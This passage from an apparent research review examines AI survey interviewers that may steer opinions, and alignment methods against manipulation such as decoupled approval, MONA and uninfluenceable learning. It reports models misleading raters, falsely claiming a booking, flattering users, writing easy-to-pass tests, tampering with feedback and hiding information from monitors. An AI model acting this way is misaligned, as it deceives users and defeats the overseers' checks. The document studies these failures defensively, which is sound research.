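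Austin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 2,243 Americans and questions about immigration and tariffs. Some people answered one fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", and others talked to an AI. The conversations produced about 70 more words on immigration than the fixed question did, more than doubling the total, and 0.75 more reasons per person. People were almost as satisfied with the conversations as with the ordinary forms. But the AI also asked more questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much its ability to adapt contributed. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* includes a better control, four extra follow-up questions that were the same for everyone.

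The evidence that people are more honest with an AI is less direct. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for subjects such as money and sexuality, where people may want to make a good impression on a human interviewer. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer was running it reported less fear of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a person was.

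But an ordinary web form may provide much of the same benefit. Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau (2008) asked university graduates about things like failed courses and checked the answers against university records. People reported embarrassing facts more accurately on a web form than to a human interviewer on the telephone. To show that talking to an AI makes people more candid, researchers would have to compare it with a private form, using facts they could check.

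### How far the conversation moves opinions

In one version of their experiment, Austin and colleagues had people talk to the AI before choosing an answer. These people's support for legal status for undocumented immigrants was 0.35 points higher than the others' on a seven-point scale, the same difference as if about one person in three had moved up one point. Their answers on tariffs showed no such shift. The researchers had told the AI not to ask leading questions. But the respondents also read a line saying they had now thought the issue through, so the conversation may not have caused the whole shift.

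In another version, people chose an answer, explained it to the AI, and chose again later in the survey. The results below are differences from a group that gave no explanation.

| | Fixed "why" question | Conversation with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people who changed their answer: immigration | 6 in 100 | 13 in 100 |
| Extra people who changed their answer: tariffs | 3 in 100 | 8 in 100 |
| Shift towards the extremes: immigration | 0.057 points | 0.064 points |
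| Shift towards the extremes: tariffs | 0.024 points | 0.045 points |

Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a summary for the public, emphasises that the AI made views more extreme. These shifts were tiny, and on immigration the fixed question produced nearly the same shift, though its effects were too small to separate reliably from zero. Much of the polarisation seems to come from explaining one's views. The conversation did make more people change their answers, perhaps because the AI was instructed to find out whether they were open to counter-arguments. Austin and colleagues say researchers have no clear way to decide whether the answer before or after such a conversation is the "true" one.

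An AI that has a position can also move people toward it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant that suggested words as they typed and favoured one side. People who used it argued for its side more often, and their answers to a later survey moved the same way. In later experiments with more than 2,500 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on several political issues, and warning people that the assistant was biased did not prevent the shifts. An AI interviewer that suggests answers could influence people in much the same way, especially someone who is looking for words.

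An AI can move people further by arguing openly. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

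The AI systems in these persuasion experiments were trying to persuade people, so the results show what an interviewer might be able to do if it gained from an answer. They don't show that interviewers persuade people in ordinary use. The experiment by Austin and colleagues is closer to ordinary use, and it found small shifts that varied with the subject. Designers should consider both results, because an interviewer that tested as nearly neutral could become persuasive after a change in its instructions or training.

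### A company that interviews people about its own product

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, uses Claude to interview people about AI. It sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in what they say. It says it uses the findings to help shape Claude and shares them with policymakers.

Anthropic (2025) tested the method on 1,250 people recruited through crowdworking sites: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative workers. Staff gave Claude the research goals and their own hypotheses about each group. Claude drafted an interview plan, staff edited it, and Claude held text interviews of 10 to 15 minutes. Staff and AI tools then analysed the transcripts. Giving an interviewer the hypotheses is risky even when nobody has bad intentions, because the interviewer may press harder for the answers it expects.

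One result suggests that people's descriptions of how they used AI didn't match their behaviour. About 65% said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks, while 35% said that it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of what people do with Claude, the split was 47% to 49%. Anthropic suggests several possible reasons, including that the two groups may have differed and that people may have wanted to give a good impression. It also warns that knowing an AI was asking about their use of AI could have affected people's answers.

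For the second, far larger study, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, Anthropic invited Claude users to take part over one week in December, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did. Claude asked a set list of questions and added its own follow-ups. It then sorted the answers into categories, rated each person's attitude to AI and picked out quotations, which staff reviewed. By this rating, 67% viewed AI positively.

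All the respondents were active Claude users, and they described their hopes before Claude asked about their concerns. Both choices could have raised that figure, as Anthropic acknowledges. It argues that the interview's structure can't explain everything, because hopes and the matching fears occurred together at 1.6 to 3 times the baseline rate, depending on the topic, and question order alone should have produced a more even pattern. This supports the finding that many people are both hopeful and afraid, but it doesn't show whether 67% is too high. Anthropic could have measured the effect of question order by having Claude ask a random half of the respondents about their concerns first.

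The follow-ups also affected what people seemed to want. Many began by talking about productivity, then spoke of time with their families when Claude asked what that would make possible. Anthropic treats the later answer as the underlying desire, and it may well be, but asking for a deeper reason also encourages people to find one that sounds worthier. Since Claude put each person's main wish into a single category, a follow-up could move somebody from "professional excellence" (19%) to "time freedom" (11%).

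Claude also asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards the person's vision, and 81% said yes. With that wording, a single useful reply from an AI was enough to justify a yes.

Outside critics have concentrated on the sample and the method. *Before You Cite That Study*, a personal blog post, points out that Anthropic interviewed Claude users because those were the people it could reach. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, object that Anthropic didn't disclose the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions in the larger study. They also argue that human interviewers, unlike an AI, can examine how their background affects an interview and tell readers about it. The missing prompts matter more for detecting steering, because outsiders could test them if they were published. A reader of Cotter and colleagues'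 article replied that human researchers could hardly have conducted 80,000 interviews in so many languages.

Anthropic did publish some unwelcome results, including that 27% of people worried that AI is unreliable and 11% that it is too agreeable. The published findings contain no evidence that Claude slanted its follow-up questions to help Anthropic. But Claude conducted the interviews and classified the answers, so a bias in the model could have entered at both stages, and only Anthropic's staff could have noticed it.

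### When the AI writes what people approve

An interviewer can show people a summary of their views and ask whether it is right. People may check the summary less carefully after a helpful conversation, so this step may give them less control than it seems to.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The AI assistant first asked half of them two clarifying questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as having the lock installed within a week. People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including those with mistakes. They were more likely to accept a mistake in a part the questions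 had covered than in other parts.

The recommendations in that group were also tailored to people's answers, and the tailoring may have reassured them as much as the questions did. People may notice a mistake about their own values more readily than one about a lock, though an earlier experiment gives reason to doubt it. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) had people fill in a form about moral principles, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements and asked them to explain their answers. About 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

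Training on ratings (RLHF) raises the same problem on a much larger scale, because the AI writes the replies that people compare. In the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers under time limits, before and after RLHF. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming tasks.

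In Williams and Carroll's experiments with simulated users, from the same year, a booking assistant learned to claim it had made a reservation when the system had failed. Using another AI to filter out bad replies helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation that the filter missed. The experiments used small models in artificial settings. A similar problem appeared in a publicly available model in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. The company later said that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

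A model can also distort the ratings by offering good qualities and bad ones together. Take 100 pairs of replies in which one reply mentions a certain brand and the other doesn't, and suppose the reply with the brand is better written in 80 of them. A rater who cares only about the writing will choose it 80 times. If a reward model attributes those choices to the brand, the formula for comparisons gives the brand a bonus of

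ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 points,

though nobody wanted it. A reward model that also recognises good writing would give a smaller bonus, but it can't fully separate the two if they nearly always occur together.

Hahm and colleagues call this kind of influence "alignment tampering". In their main experiment, the biased replies contained a particular word, and another AI model ranked the replies by how helpful and harmless they were. After training on those rankings, the share of replies with the word rose from 19% to almost 100%. In a separate test with pairs of otherwise similar replies, the AI that did the ranking preferred the one without the word 79% of the time. So the bias spread even though the judge, if anything, disliked it. Human raters showed a similar pattern. They preferred the biased reply to the unbiased one in 36% of all pairs and did the reverse in about 1%. (In the other pairs,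 both replies were biased or neither was.)

The researchers also tested nine other biases, including brand promotion, political propaganda and self-preservation. When they generated several replies and kept the one the reward model scored highest, all nine became more common. Existing remedies either failed to solve the problem or made the replies worse.

Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias on purpose. When biased and unbiased replies were equally good, the bias didn't grow. They haven't shown that a model would develop such a link by itself, that it would do so to protect a goal, or that this has happened in a deployed system. Developers can weaken the link by including replies from other models or people. If developers already know which bias to look for, they can also ask raters about it separately.

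### Separating the interviewer from the learner

The most direct safeguard is to use an interviewer that gains nothing from any particular answer. A survey's designers can choose a different model from the one that will learn from the results, and prevent that second model from writing the interviewer's instructions or choosing its follow-up questions. The interviewer then has no reason to use what it learns about a person to steer them toward a more favourable answer.

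The learner still needs the interviewer's questions. With only the answers, it is a face-value learner and can't correct for a leading question. But from full transcripts it also learns which arguments and phrases persuade people. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, a recommender that started with information only about people's preferences served them better at first, then worse as it also learned their weaknesses. The designers can have a third system estimate the questions' effect and send the learner corrected results, but someone then has to check that system too.

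The reward used to train the interviewer can also give it a stake by accident. If developers reward it for satisfied respondents, it may learn to agree with them. If they reward it for long answers, it may dwell on whatever people like to talk about. Even if they reward it for how well its reports predict people's later choices, it could gain by talking people into simpler and more predictable views. A company that chooses and pays for the interviewer can also pass on its own interest through the instructions, even if the model comes from a competitor.

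An independent AI isn't necessarily neutral either. Models from different developers can share assumptions, as Yang's analysts did, and the AI that Austin and colleagues used had nothing to gain from the shift on immigration.

### Scripts and comparison groups

A fixed script removes the interviewer's freedom to adapt. Designers can script every question, or script only the main questions and let the AI write the follow-ups, as Guven and colleagues did. The second option still lets an AI press one side harder than the other. An AI may also fail to follow its instructions. Austin and colleagues told theirs to ask no more than three follow-ups, but it sometimes asked more. On the first day of Guven and colleagues' experiment, the AI repeated questions and once wrote long passages about something else, so the researchers discarded that day's four interviews and revised the system.

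Using the same script also doesn't guarantee that the same model conducts every interview. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, the company that supplied the interviewer model withdrew it between two groups of participants, and the researchers had to use its successor with the same instructions. Running a model on one's own server prevents this, which is partly why Guven and colleagues did so.

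But strict scripts can also make answers less accurate. Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad (1997) gave people descriptions of imaginary situations, and interviewers asked them factual questions about these situations by telephone. When it was unclear how a question applied, people answered correctly 28% of the time if the interviewer could only repeat the wording, and 87% if the interviewer could explain it. The interviews with explanations also took much longer. The designers could let the AI use an approved list to explain words such as "helpful", which would keep much of the benefit without letting it improvise.

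A comparison group that answers without the AI shows how far the AI interviewer moves the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 53%, a survey needs about 4,400 people in each group. Changes in opposite directions can still cancel out in the average, and a shift may come from either persuasion or useful reflection. The form the comparison group answers also affects its responses, so they aren't necessarily the correct standard.

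### Transcripts and respondents' approval

Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders look for leading questions, uneven follow-ups and summaries that don't match what people said. Anthropic published all 1,250 interviews from its first study, with the participants' consent. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) then showed that removing names and other details hadn't made everyone anonymous. Of the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work, and Li linked 6 of those 24 to specific publications. Some of the publications were single-author dissertations, which identified the person. In several cases, the interviewer's follow-ups had drawn out the details that made the link possible.

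Anthropic replied that people had agreed to have their raw transcripts released and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. Li notes that the interviewer had also told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be attributed to them. People who expect strangers to identify them may be less honest, which would remove the main advantage of using an AI interviewer.

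An outside auditor could instead read a random sample in confidence. If the AI manipulates 2% of respondents, an auditor who reads 150 interviews has about a 95% chance of reading at least one case (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Recognising a case is harder, because an interviewer can steer by not asking a question, and each follow-up can look reasonable on its own. The auditor should therefore also compare how often the AI challenged people on each side.

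Respondents' approval of an interview is weak evidence that it recorded their views accurately. In Anthropic's first study, 97% of participants said the conversation had captured their thoughts well. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) treats similar ratings as evidence of comfort and clarity, and explicitly not of the accuracy or depth of the answers. It still makes sense to ask respondents to approve the summary, because they know better than any auditor what they meant.

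The designers can test whether people are checking the summaries by putting a deliberate mistake in some of them and correcting it afterwards, but the mistakes may be hard to spot. In a pilot for the clarifying-questions experiment, only 6 of 21 people noticed a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, and only 1 noticed a factual error. A better method is to have people write a sentence or two about their view before they see the AI's version, so that someone else can compare the two. This takes more effort and favours people who write easily. If they write after the interview, the conversation may also have changed what they think.

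## Removing the learner's reason to steer

Designers can fix the wording, dates, sample and interviewer's script so that the learner can't choose them, but this only works for the choices they anticipate. They can also change the learner itself so that it would gain nothing by using the choices they overlooked to steer the survey. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, each of which blocks some kinds of steering but not others. Most of the tests so far have used games and simulations.

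### Teaching the learner what each wording does

A learner that knows how a wording affects answers can correct for it, as the informed learner did with the leading question. For each wording, it needs to know how often people who favour the policy say yes and how often people who don't favour it say yes. For the leading question, these rates were 95% and 70%.

A split-ballot experiment can't supply both numbers, because it shows only how often people say yes overall. If half of them favour the policy, 82.5% will say yes to the leading question. But the total would also be 82.5% if 100% of supporters and 65% of opponents said yes, which would make a "yes" slightly stronger evidence of support, or if 82.5% of each group did, which would make it no evidence at all. To tell these cases apart, designers need people whose views they know in some other way, such as people who have campaigned for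 or against the policy, but campaigners may react to the wording differently from everyone else. When people form an opinion while answering, there is no separate view to compare with the answer.

Mistakes in these numbers restore some of the learner's reason to steer. Suppose it assumes that 70% of opponents say yes to the leading question, when 80% actually do. Its expected belief under that wording is then 0.522 instead of 0.5, so the learner gains a little by asking the leading question. If 87% of opponents say yes and the learner still assumes 70%, a large survey of opponents would leave it nearly certain that they favour the policy. An agent with a stake in the result could also gain by underestimating the effect of its own wording, so somebody else has to measure that effect, and remeasure it as it changes over the years.

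### When accurate beliefs aren't enough

If somebody acts on a result only when it passes a threshold, a learner can gain from choosing which wording to use, even with perfect knowledge of every wording. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how large this gain can be. In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the findings honestly. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5.

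Now put a council in the judge's place. It starts with a probability of 0.3 that most residents favour a plan, and it will adopt the plan if a survey raises that to 0.5. An AI that gains from adoption designs the survey, and the council knows the design. The survey always reports support if residents favour the plan, and it also reports support 3/7 of the time if they don't. The chance of a favourable report is

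0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

After such a report, the probability that residents favour the plan is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough.

| Survey | Council adopts the plan | Council's decision matches residents' wishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% of the time | 70% |
| Always accurate | 30% | 100% |
| Designed by the AI | 60% | 70% |

The council adopts the plan twice as often as residents favour it, even though nobody has lied to the council. Its decisions are no better than if it had rejected the plan without asking anyone.

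The council's later beliefs have to average 0.3, and it adopts the plan only when its belief is at least 0.5, so no survey design can get the plan adopted more than 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of the time. The 91% that an AI achieved earlier by choosing when to stop is the same kind of limit, 0.5 / 0.55. Nobody can tune a real survey this finely, so an actual AI would usually achieve less.

The calculation also suggests two remedies. If the council demands a probability of 0.9, the most the AI can achieve falls to 33%, close to the honest 30%. But the council will then reject some popular plans when an honest survey leaves it in doubt. Designers could instead reward the AI in proportion to the final belief. With 100 points for certainty, the AI would expect 30 points from any survey design, as long as everyone interprets the results correctly. This doesn't help if the AI actually gains from the council's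 decision.

### Making the learner indifferent to the answer

Armstrong proposed adjusting the learner's goals so that it neither gains nor loses when those goals change. The idea came from work on off switches. An AI that expects someone to switch it off has a reason to take control of the switch. A designer could give it the false belief that nobody will use the switch, but false beliefs may have unpredictable effects. Armstrong instead changed the AI's goals so that it values being shut down exactly as much as continuing to run.

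For value learning, suppose that an AI pursues a utility function u, which scores each way the world might turn out. A signal, such as a survey result, then tells it to pursue v instead. Its overall score becomes

U = v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u) + C.

- v is what the AI pursues from now on.
- E(v | u → v) is how much v it expects to achieve if the change goes through. Subtracting this means that it gains nothing by getting an easy new goal and loses nothing by getting a hard one.
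- E(u | u → u) is how much u it would have expected to achieve if the change had failed. Adding this compensates it for giving up u.
- C is a constant left over from earlier changes.

Armstrong gives the third term a definite meaning by passing the signal through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. After the change, every term except v is a fixed number, so the other terms don't affect how the AI pursues v.

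In the Cake or Death example, the AI has worked out that it will hear "cake" if it asks. The formula gives it the same expected score whatever it does:

| | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ask, when it can make one cake or three deaths | 1 | 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Ask, when it can make three cakes or one death | 3 | 3 − 3 + 1.5 = 1.5 |

The agent has no reason to avoid the question in the second row or to give anything up to get the answer in the third. Armstrong proves that it pursues u fully until the change and v fully afterwards, provided that it can achieve only a limited amount of either. He also proves that it is indifferent between becoming a v-agent and becoming a w-agent if it can choose either without reducing u.

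But an agent that is indifferent to which answer it gets has no reason to make sure the answer is right. If u rewards speed and a leading question takes a second less to ask than a neutral one, the agent will ask the leading question.

An indifferent learner also has no reason to maintain the mechanism that updates its goals. An AI that is indifferent to its off switch might take the switch apart for raw materials. Citing a 2015 paper on corrigibility that he wrote with Nate Soares and others, Armstrong notes that an indifferent learner might likewise neglect its updating mechanism or build other agents without one.

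The AI will also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. Suppose it manages a town's parks and currently pursues low costs, but expects next month's survey to make it value old trees. If felling the trees today saves one pound, it will fell them. The formula subtracts the amount of v the AI expects when its goal changes, so the AI loses nothing if no trees are left by then. Armstrong says that indifference requires this behaviour, though designers may not want it. They could add a preference for learning, which would disturb the indifference, but he thinks they could estimate the effect precisely.

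### Learning what people would have said

Another approach makes the AI's goal depend on something it can't change. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward written in an envelope. If designers tell a new agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote an hour ago, it can only find out what that reward is. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. But they can also tell it to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in the next hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message gives it no evidence of what the person would have written.

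To apply this to any learning process, designers choose a default policy, which is a fixed way for the AI to behave. For each environment the AI might be in, they ask what would happen under the default and what the original learning process would conclude:

P(reward function | environment) = Σ P(history | default policy, environment) × P(reward function | history)

The sum covers all complete histories. The AI doesn't have to follow the default. It can learn from its actions which environment it is in, but its goal depends only on what the default would have led to, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

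Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a small grid version of the child choosing between banking and medicine. Collecting money scores 10 if banking is the right career, collecting a stethoscope scores 1 if medicine is, and every move subtracts 0.1. The ordinary learner accepts the answer of the first parent it asks. The counterfactual learner's default policy is to walk to the mother, so the right career for it is the one she would name.

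| What the learner expects | Ordinary learner | Score | Counterfactual learner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then gets the money | 9.5 | Goes straight to the money | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Avoids both and takes the money | −0.1 | Goes straight to the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |

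In the first case, the ordinary learner knows what its mother will say but has to hear it before the money counts in full. In the second, it expects a score of 4.9 because its goals stay evenly split as long as it doesn't ask. In the third, it expects 5.2, but it pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree. (If the learners know that the parents agree but think either answer equally likely, they behave identically.)

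The researchers scored both learners by what the mother would say, which is also the counterfactual learner's target. So the experiment shows that this learner doesn't ask pointless questions, avoid unwelcome answers or prefer a convenient source, but it can't show that the mother was the right person to ask.

In a survey, the default might be for an outside body to put an approved question to a random sample on a fixed date. If the survey never takes place, the AI has to predict the answers, and nobody can check its prediction. Designers could instead carry out the default with a small group the AI never reaches, and let only that group's answers determine the AI's goal. The AI would then have no reason to steer anyone else, but a strong reason to find the group.

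Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that "asking" must be defined in advance, which is a serious limit here. If a notification on a phone counts, the default may describe a survey that hardly anyone noticed, and the AI will pursue its result. Letting people modify the process later would almost certainly make it riggable again. Suppose the council discovers after a year that the approved question confused people. If the council is allowed to replace the question, the AI has a reason to influence that decision; otherwise, the AI keeps pursuing the result of a confusing question.

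### Feedback the action can't affect

Developers can also collect all their feedback before the AI starts to act, then freeze the reward model they fit to it. The AI then can't gain by influencing people's opinions before the next survey, because no later answer affects its goal. Freezing doesn't prevent steering in the original survey, and it works badly once the AI starts doing things that nobody rated. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried it on the video game Pong, and some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

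In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) keep collecting feedback but separate it from the action the AI takes. At each step, the AI draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one, asks a person how much they approve of the other, and trains only on that answer.

Suppose people would rate help at 6 and flattery at 4, but being flattered puts them in a good mood that adds 5 points to their next rating, whatever it is about. The AI starts by helping half the time and flattering half the time.

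| | Average rating of help | Average rating of flattery | What the AI learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rate the action the AI just took | 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 | To flatter |
| People rate an independently drawn action | 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 | 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 | To help |

The good mood still distorts the ratings in the second row, but it raises both by the same amount. The proofs assume that tampering shifts all ratings equally, whatever the question is about.

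Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. If flattery adds 5 points only to ratings of flattery, its average rating in the second row is 4 + 2.5 = 6.5, against 6 for help, and the AI learns to flatter. If it had started out flattering people only 10% of the time, the average would have been 4.5, and it would have learned to help. The researchers suspect that their guarantees may still hold as long as such actions stay rare enough. Decoupling can therefore deal with a respondent whose mood or tiredness affects every answer, but it may not work for a leading question, which shifts answers about one policy in particular.

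They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the AI collects apples. The distance between two blocks records its feedback, and the AI can push the blocks. They used two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradients:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
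| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the AI couldn't tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The best decoupled version disturbed the blocks only as often as the AI did when it had nothing to gain (last row). The penalty failed because the AI learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed. If a survey team penalised its AI for every leading question the team caught, the AI could likewise learn to ask leading questions that are harder to catch.

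Each result averages two training runs. A program trained on the true rewards, rather than people, supplied the approval, so the experiment provides little evidence about human raters, who would have to judge actions they never see. When an AI asks only a few questions, it is simpler and practical to have the AI propose each one in writing and a reviewer score it before any respondent hears it. Uesato and colleagues use a version of this to explain their method, because an action can't affect a score it has already received.

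### Judging one step at a time

Some steering takes several steps. An AI might spend a month sending residents alarming notices about crime and then ask whether they want more cameras. The notices pay off only because of the later question. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover such plans because it credits an action with the rewards that follow:

score = reward now + expected later rewards.

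Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the later rewards with an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be:

score = reward now + overseer's approval.

Under MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the AI can still learn to do things that help later, but only when the overseer can see why they would. The overseer doesn't have to detect manipulation, because the alarming notices get no reward unless they seem like a good idea to the overseer when the AI sends them.

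One of the experiments closely resembles the case of the contractor who wrote her own satisfaction form. A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its score depended on whether the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on thorough ones that it hadn't written.

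In another experiment, a monitor penalised the model for mentioning a fact it was supposed to ignore. Ordinary training taught the model to pass the information from one step to the next in a form that the monitor missed, but MONA training did not. The model did hide the information under MONA when the researchers had a fixed copy of it finish the task and based approval on the outcome, instead of on a prediction of whether the step would be useful. So an organisation that rewarded its AI interviewer whenever a report later pleased the council would lose much of MONA's protection.

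MONA doesn't stop the AI from manipulating the overseer or a respondent in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't prevent flattery within one reply, and it can't prevent a single leading question either. They recommend keeping steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. In an interview, that would mean approving each question rather than the whole conversation.

MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer can't understand. The researchers' example is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025 the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and advised closer monitoring first.

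Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied what happens when the approval comes from an imperfect program. Camera Dropbox is a small grid game in which the AI should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees the box go in. If the AI blocks the camera, it can push in a second box and score twice. In the data released with the original MONA work, an ordinary learner cheated 91.5% of the time, while a MONA learner with perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

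Heath then trained a program to predict approval and used it in place of the perfect version. The best learner with this approval never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It may have needed more training, since it had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Until someone runs the longer version, this is weak evidence that approximate approval is safe, because a learner that rarely does the task has few chances to cheat.

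### Opinions as something to leave alone

An ordinary reward is a poor way to protect people's opinions, because somebody would have to say which opinions are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something "delicate" if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their method scores each action as if the delicate thing had developed as it would have under some default behaviour. The AI then gets credit for its other effects, but none for results it achieves by changing people's opinions.

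In the simplest example, an AI earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person standing next to a river blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and scores 10. The path-specific agent evaluates the short route as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If it knocks the person in by accident, it will use the short route, because its objective doesn't require keeping everything as it was.

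In the home care example, support for machine carers reached 60% with the AI but stayed at 30% without it. The AI would be scored as if support were still 30%. It would gain nothing by telling lonely people that their carers found them a burden, but it would also get no credit for machines that people tried and liked.

This requires a good estimate of how opinions would have developed on their own. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that experiments alone generally can't provide that estimate for effects lasting more than one step, so designers have to add assumptions or use a simulation.

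Removing the incentive may also not be enough to protect people. In a simulated recommender system, users came to like whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed this change without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and scoring recommendations against users' original tastes worked about as well as the more elaborate defaults. But tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if behaviour that isn't aimed at people's opinions rarely changes them for the worse, which the researchers call stability. They treat frozen preference models, counterfactual rewards and decoupled approval as special cases of their method, so these need stability too. Surveys often lack stability. The interviewer that Austin and colleagues used had no stake in the result, yet respondents who talked to it first gave different answers about immigration.

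A penalty can also cover accidental changes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to predict how a recommender will change its users' preferences before it is released. Designers define which shifts count as safe and penalise the system for departing from them. In simulations, penalised systems stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones. The method depends on a model of how preferences lead to choices, which can't be checked against any independent record of people's preferences. The designers' definition of "safe" also determines what people may learn from the AI. If it allows no change at all, the AI is penalised even when someone changes their mind for a good reason.

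### Fixed targets and changing minds

A frozen reward model, a counterfactual target or a path-specific score ties the AI's goal to opinions it can't affect, so the AI has no reason to steer people. But if someone changes their mind because the AI showed them a good argument, the AI will keep serving their old view.

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, illustrates the problem with a story about an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. (A corrigible AI is roughly one that helps its user and keeps the user in control.) The valet could manipulate him by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top, but should obviously choose a representative selection. It is harder to say what the valet should do if the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his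 prime, but misremembers what he was like then. And if he wants to give the money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good, almost any honest lesson will shape his values. Armstrong argues that a list of forbidden techniques can't solve the problem, since a capable AI might convince people of anything in one pleasant conversation.

In the comments, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, suggested asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it admits it is trying to change the user's beliefs in a way the user wouldn't endorse, the user can tell it to stop. If it lies, it has to keep the lie consistent through every further question. Armstrong replied that a truthful answer can also mislead. For example, the valet could say he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible.

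Another commenter, Wei Dai, imagined an AI that hides nothing from the user. It says that the user should probably value X, and offers to go through the arguments for and against. But it gives some kinds of argument too much weight, and explains them so clearly that the user is wrongly convinced. Wei Dai asked whether such an AI should serve the user as they were before the conversation or as they are now. Christiano chose the current user, because only then can the user keep correcting the AI. Wei Dai objected that the AI can change the values behind those corrections, so small errors about how people want their values to change could build up into large ones. Many people also have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, which leaves the decision largely to the AI.

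Christiano answered that people also make moral mistakes when they think without help, and that an AI could be cautious about anything irreversible. He thought changes in work, schooling and religion over the past few centuries may have done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they never endorsed. Wei Dai doubted that caution would work while everything else was changing quickly. He wanted an AI at least as good at moral questions as at persuasion. They eventually agreed that keeping an AI under its user's control doesn't settle how the user's values should develop, though Christiano considered that question a much lower priority.

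A commenter under *Uninfluenceable learning agents* questions whether the AI needs a long-term target at all. If people trust some process of reflection to work out what they want in the long run, they could use the same process to decide what the AI should do next. Decoupled approval and MONA come closer to this, since they rely on people's judgment of each action and can adjust when people change their minds. But an AI can influence that judgment by talking to people.

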